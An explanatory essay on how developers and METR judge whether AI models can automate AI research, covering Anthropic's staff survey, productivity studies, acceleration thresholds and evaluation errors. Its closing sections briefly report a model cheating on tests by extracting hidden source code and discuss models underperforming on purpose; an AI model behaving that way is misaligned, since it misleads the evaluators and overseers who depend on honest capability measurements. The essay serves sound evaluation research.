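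How sure a developer needs to be depends on how bad each mistake would be. If leaving a dangerous model without safeguards would be 50 times as bad as putting unnecessary safeguards on a harmless one, safeguards are worth having whenever the chance of danger is above about 2 percent. Knowing only that the chance is below 50 percent would not be enough to decide whether to add them.

### The Opus 4.6 survey

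By February 2026, Anthropic's models had saturated most of its tests of autonomous work. The company therefore based its finding about Opus 4.6 mainly on an internal survey of 16 staff, according to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). The most important question was whether the model could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)".

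Eleven people chose that answer and five did not. Anthropic messaged the five directly and concluded that they either had been thinking of an easier or different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. Anthropic then stated in its public report that none of the participants believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold.

That was not quite accurate. One of the five had never directly answered the question, though Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". METR (2026) originally objected in its review that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative answer. METR dropped the objection from an updated version because it expected Anthropic to correct the report.

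METR's other criticisms remained. If all 16 people had given the model a 40 percent chance of being able to do the job, all 16 would have ticked "unlikely". The survey's wording may also have encouraged low answers. It opened with a statement to staff that it was one of the main inputs for ruling Anthropic's next safety level in or out, and the table with the key question was about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months".

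The follow-up messages could have pushed the results in the same direction. Anthropic questioned only people whose answers implied more risk, so it could correct answers that overstated the risk but not those that understated it. People may also find it harder to give an alarming answer in a conversation than on a form. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic put strong pressure on anyone, but METR saw only summaries of the exchanges.

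METR also questioned whether the survey measured the right thing. AI progress could become much faster even if no model fully replaced the researchers, for example if AI carried out every experiment and analysed the results while people chose the research direction. Anthropic also had not argued for its assumption that AI research would be automated before other dangerous kinds of research, such as work on biological weapons. METR thought the assumption was probably right but wanted evidence, such as comparisons of AI with experts in each field.

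METR recommended that future surveys use neutral wording, sample more people, and describe how long each person had used the model. It suggested adding an answer such as "very unlikely", defined as a chance below 1 percent, or letting people enter any percentage. It also wanted Anthropic to report measures that might give earlier warning, such as how quickly its training methods were becoming more efficient and how much it was spending on research.

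Despite all this, METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. Its own tests had shown limits to what the model could do, and after months of public use there were no credible reports of the model substantially automating a dangerous field of science. Anthropic's private evidence, including examples of the model's mistakes, also supported the conclusion. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the evidence in Anthropic's original report.

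The months of public use are good evidence, but the developer could not have used them to decide whether to release the model, because this kind of evidence only exists after release.

### What 16 answers can rule out

Suppose all 16 people had said "unlikely" the first time. If a proportion p of all such staff would have said "likely", the chance of a random sample of 16 containing none of them is (1 − p)¹⁶. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 percent:

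p = 1 − 0.05^(1/16) ≈ 0.17

Even a unanimous survey is therefore compatible with about one in six such staff believing that the model could do the job. The same method gives these bounds for other results:

| Answered "likely" | Upper bound on the share of all such staff |
|---|---|
| 5 of 16 | 55% |
| 0 of 15 | 18% |
| 0 of 16 | 17% |
| 0 of 59 | 5% |
| 0 of 299 | 1% |

The first row treats the five original answers as "likely", and the second leaves out the person who never answered. Anthropic's follow-up messages changed the bound far more than any realistic increase in sample size would have, so it matters a lot whether the messages were fair.

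These figures put a limit on how many staff hold a given opinion, but not on what the model can do. Even if 299 researchers all said "unlikely", they could all be wrong for the same reason. For example, they might all have used the model with the same clumsy tools and not know what it could do with better ones.

### How well people judge their own speed-up

METR had reason to doubt the staff's judgment. In 2025 it ran a trial in which 16 experienced open-source developers worked on 246 real tasks from software projects they knew well. METR randomly chose which tasks they could use AI on. The developers expected AI to cut their working time by 24 percent, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20 percent, but they took 19 percent longer with AI.

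The developers used AI tools from early 2025, so the slowdown is weak evidence about today's models. Their misjudgment is more relevant, because they had just done the work themselves and still thought the tools had sped them up.

They overrated AI, and if Anthropic's staff did the same, the survey overstated the risk. But the staff had the harder task of estimating what the model might do after three months of improvements, and METR was especially sceptical of such estimates from people who had not used a model much. The bias may differ in size and direction between the two questions, so nobody can simply correct the survey for it.

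Repeating the trial has become difficult. In February 2026 METR announced a new design because wider use of AI was causing selection effects in its second study, according to a notice reproduced by Longterm Wiki. Developers who depend on AI may refuse to join a trial that could stop them from using it, or may not submit the tasks where it helps most. The trial would then measure the people and tasks that benefit least, and understate the speed-up.

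Surveys have continued, and their results depend on the question. Participants in a survey by METR (2026) reported that AI had made them about three times as fast but their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. The gap makes sense if people use AI partly for jobs they would otherwise have skipped, such as polishing a chart. METR also found tentative reasons to doubt the size of the reported gains.

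Anthropic staff have reported larger gains. According to Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a literal fourfold gain would mean that AI helps Anthropic as much as if each technical employee could, without AI, do four hours of work in every hour, including meetings and thinking. The post's author considered that very unlikely.

Evaluators can also look at what staff produce. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated that under standard economic models this implies researchers' output had more than doubled, provided each line of code was as good and as concise as before. That condition is doubtful because AI can easily write more lines than a job needs. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions and conclusion.

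### Documented shortcomings

A list of a model's failings can be more useful than a survey because other people can check it. METR's evaluation of Mythos 5 describes two failings. The model sometimes misread nuanced instructions in difficult tasks. On an open-ended research task, it also made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise, a failing that bears directly on research judgment.

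A few mistakes don't show that a model can't do the job, since junior researchers make mistakes too. Evaluators need to know how often the mistakes happen, and whether clearer instructions or a second model checking the work would prevent them. They also need to repeat the exercise for each new model, because a developer can train a model to avoid a known weakness.

Outside evaluations now appear in Anthropic's system cards, the documents it publishes with new models. METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 for ten business days on five tasks, including rating philosophical arguments from LMCA. METR asked whether the model would dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so while the model was in development. METR (2026) also reported that Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November, was substantially better than the earlier Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks. METR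 thought full automation of AI research was unlikely, but said it was uncertain.

### Measuring the pace of research

These newer questions are about a whole company's progress, and Anthropic's safety policy has shifted toward the same kind of question. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes a threshold in the version of the policy that took effect in July. Anthropic reaches it when capabilities are improving, or the company expects them to improve, at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to research. The acceleration must also plausibly be due to AI rather than other causes, such as more computing power.

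With the new question, evaluators don't have to decide what counts as replacing a person. It also covers the case METR raised, in which people still choose the research direction but AI does the rest. However, progress can only be measured after it has happened, so the models responsible may have been in use for months before anyone sees the acceleration. Evaluators also can't observe how fast Anthropic would have progressed without AI, just as a city that tries only one water policy can't observe how another would have worked.

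In its public risk report in August, Anthropic acknowledged a considerable speed-up from AI but put it at less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that a factor above two seemed plausible. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement was therefore consistent with the estimate but gave readers little idea of how close the estimate was to the twofold threshold. Benzinga (2026) reports that Anthropic also said it was less confident than before, because its most concrete task-based tests were saturating.

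On November 5, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on July 15 were low, but thought these models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

The second was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Over 11 weeks, a small team examined staff surveys and data on released and unreleased models, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. According to Lorica, METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the speedup, and tentatively credited AI with about 80 percent of the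 current acceleration.

The figure of two is uncertain. Estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and the figure drops to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. That range is too wide for a developer to rule out a doubling or for a critic to prove one. AI also may not have caused the whole increase. If the pace went from 1 to 2 and AI caused 80 percent of the increase, AI alone would have raised it to only 1.8.

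Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, thinks the evidence shows that Anthropic has already crossed the July threshold. Anthropic said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. The difference between these positions is small compared with the uncertainty in the measurement.

Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the material could help other AI developers move faster. METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, but readers cannot check the reasoning behind its main conclusions. Some of that reasoning may be debatable, since METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

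Readers therefore have to rely partly on METR's independence. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, although AI companies give it access to their models and free use of them. METR could also see evidence that a fully independent outsider could not. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that someone who looked only at released models could argue that the pace had not changed apart from one jump. The acceleration is much clearer when the data include models that Anthropic has not released.

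The assessment is weaker evidence about research judgment, because its main public measure is an index of benchmark results, and benchmarks mostly contain tasks with clear answers. Epoch AI similarly found an acceleration on three measures in public data, but those measures were concentrated in programming and mathematics, and Epoch warned that progress might not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check. A company could double its pace on such benchmarks with models that run experiments very well but cannot identify which ones are worth running.

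### From the pace of progress to the speed of researchers

Cotra tried to work backward from the doubling to how much AI must be helping each researcher. Capabilities improve through more computing power and through better methods. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, methods have to improve two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally, in which case the rate of discovery grows with the square root of labour:

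required speed-up in labour = (speed-up in discovery)²

A two- to threefold speed-up in discovery then requires four to nine times as much labour. Cotra raises the estimate to about ten times because new ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. She notes that this is close to the twelvefold gain Anthropic staff informally report.

The result depends heavily on the square root. If labour counted for two-thirds of the process and computing power for one-third, the same speed-up in discovery would need only about three to five times as much labour, before allowing for new ideas becoming harder to find. The match with staff reports is also less reassuring than it looks, because METR's trial showed that people can badly misjudge their own speed. Cotra calls the tenfold figure very uncertain.

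### METR's tests of judgment

On November 20, METR published an update that measured judgment more directly. Kinniment and colleagues say in its title that capabilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and "getting harder to measure". They added tasks that would take people far longer than METR's earlier tasks, and others that were more open-ended.

In one of these tasks, models designed new AI evaluations, which METR researchers then scored. Designing an evaluation requires many of the skills a research manager needs, such as deciding what is worth measuring and anticipating how a result could mislead. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. In another task, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

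The models had nevertheless improved at designing evaluations. METR described the work of newer ones, such as Opus 5.5, as "borderline above the bar", whereas a year earlier models had been "clearly below the bar". This is hard to reconcile with the finding that none of the designs was useful, unless the bar was lower than what METR's staff would want for their own work, where a competent design may still not be worth the weeks it would take to build.

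Together with the models' large gains on verifiable tasks, these results suggest that judgment still lags behind. But a few verbal grades a year apart are too little evidence to give a reliable trend or predict whether models will be clearly above the bar in six months or in three years. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish. A developer could use the November results as evidence that its current model lacks a senior researcher's judgment, but it would need to run the tests again before releasing its next model.

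TasteVal provides contrary evidence for one part of research, experiment design, where Opus 5.5 was about as efficient as strong human researchers. But TasteVal supplies the problem and the score, while METR's models had to decide what was worth measuring.

### Errors that hide ability

When a developer concludes that a model is below a threshold, the most dangerous errors are those that make the model look weaker than it is. The most common of these is probably weak elicitation. METR had ten business days with Opus 5.5, while a company that uses a model for its own research can spend months improving the tools around it.

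On tasks with an answer key, simply making more attempts can draw out more ability. If a model succeeds on 10 percent of attempts, ten independent attempts will include at least one success 65 percent of the time, and a program can find it by checking the answers. Without a key, extra attempts at a research plan, for example, help only if the person or model choosing among them can tell good plans from bad ones. Weak elicitation may therefore hide less ability on tasks of judgment than on coding tasks, but it would hide more on tasks of judgment if developers trained better graders.

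Raters may also fail to recognise work that is better than their own. METR's researchers might well score an evaluation as useless if a model designed it around a danger they had not thought of. Building a few of the rejected designs would help check whether they could find anything. LMCA has a similar weakness because it scores models by their agreement with experts. Neither problem is likely to explain results as low as last year's, but both become more serious as models become nearly as capable as the people judging them.

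A model might also underperform on purpose. Evaluators have begun to check for this by reading the model's reasoning, as METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes for GPT-5.

### Errors that exaggerate it

Other errors make a model look more capable than it is. Staff may overrate the help they get from AI, as the developers in METR's trial did. Graders may reward a confident plan that would fail, as happened with the AI research ideas that lost their lead once people tried them. And success on tidy benchmark tasks may not carry over to the messier work inside a company, which is how Naam explains the gap between forecasts and the figures from OpenAI and Google.

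Overestimates can also weaken later warnings. If developers repeatedly announced that a model had crossed a threshold and were wrong, people might take the next announcement less seriously.

Some errors can either overstate or understate a model's capability, depending on how the evaluator handles them. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR's measurement of how long a task the model could complete depended heavily on how METR treated the cheating attempts.

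Suppose a model solves 50 of 100 tasks honestly, cheats on 20 and fails 30. Its score is 70 percent if the cheated tasks count as successes and 50 percent if they count as failures. The higher score overstates what the model has shown it can do, but the lower one may understate its ability, because it might have solved some of the 20 if it had been unable to cheat. It is best to close the loopholes and run those tasks again. If there is no time for that before release, a developer trying to rule out a dangerous ability should use the higher score, and one deciding whether to trust the model with real research should use the lower.
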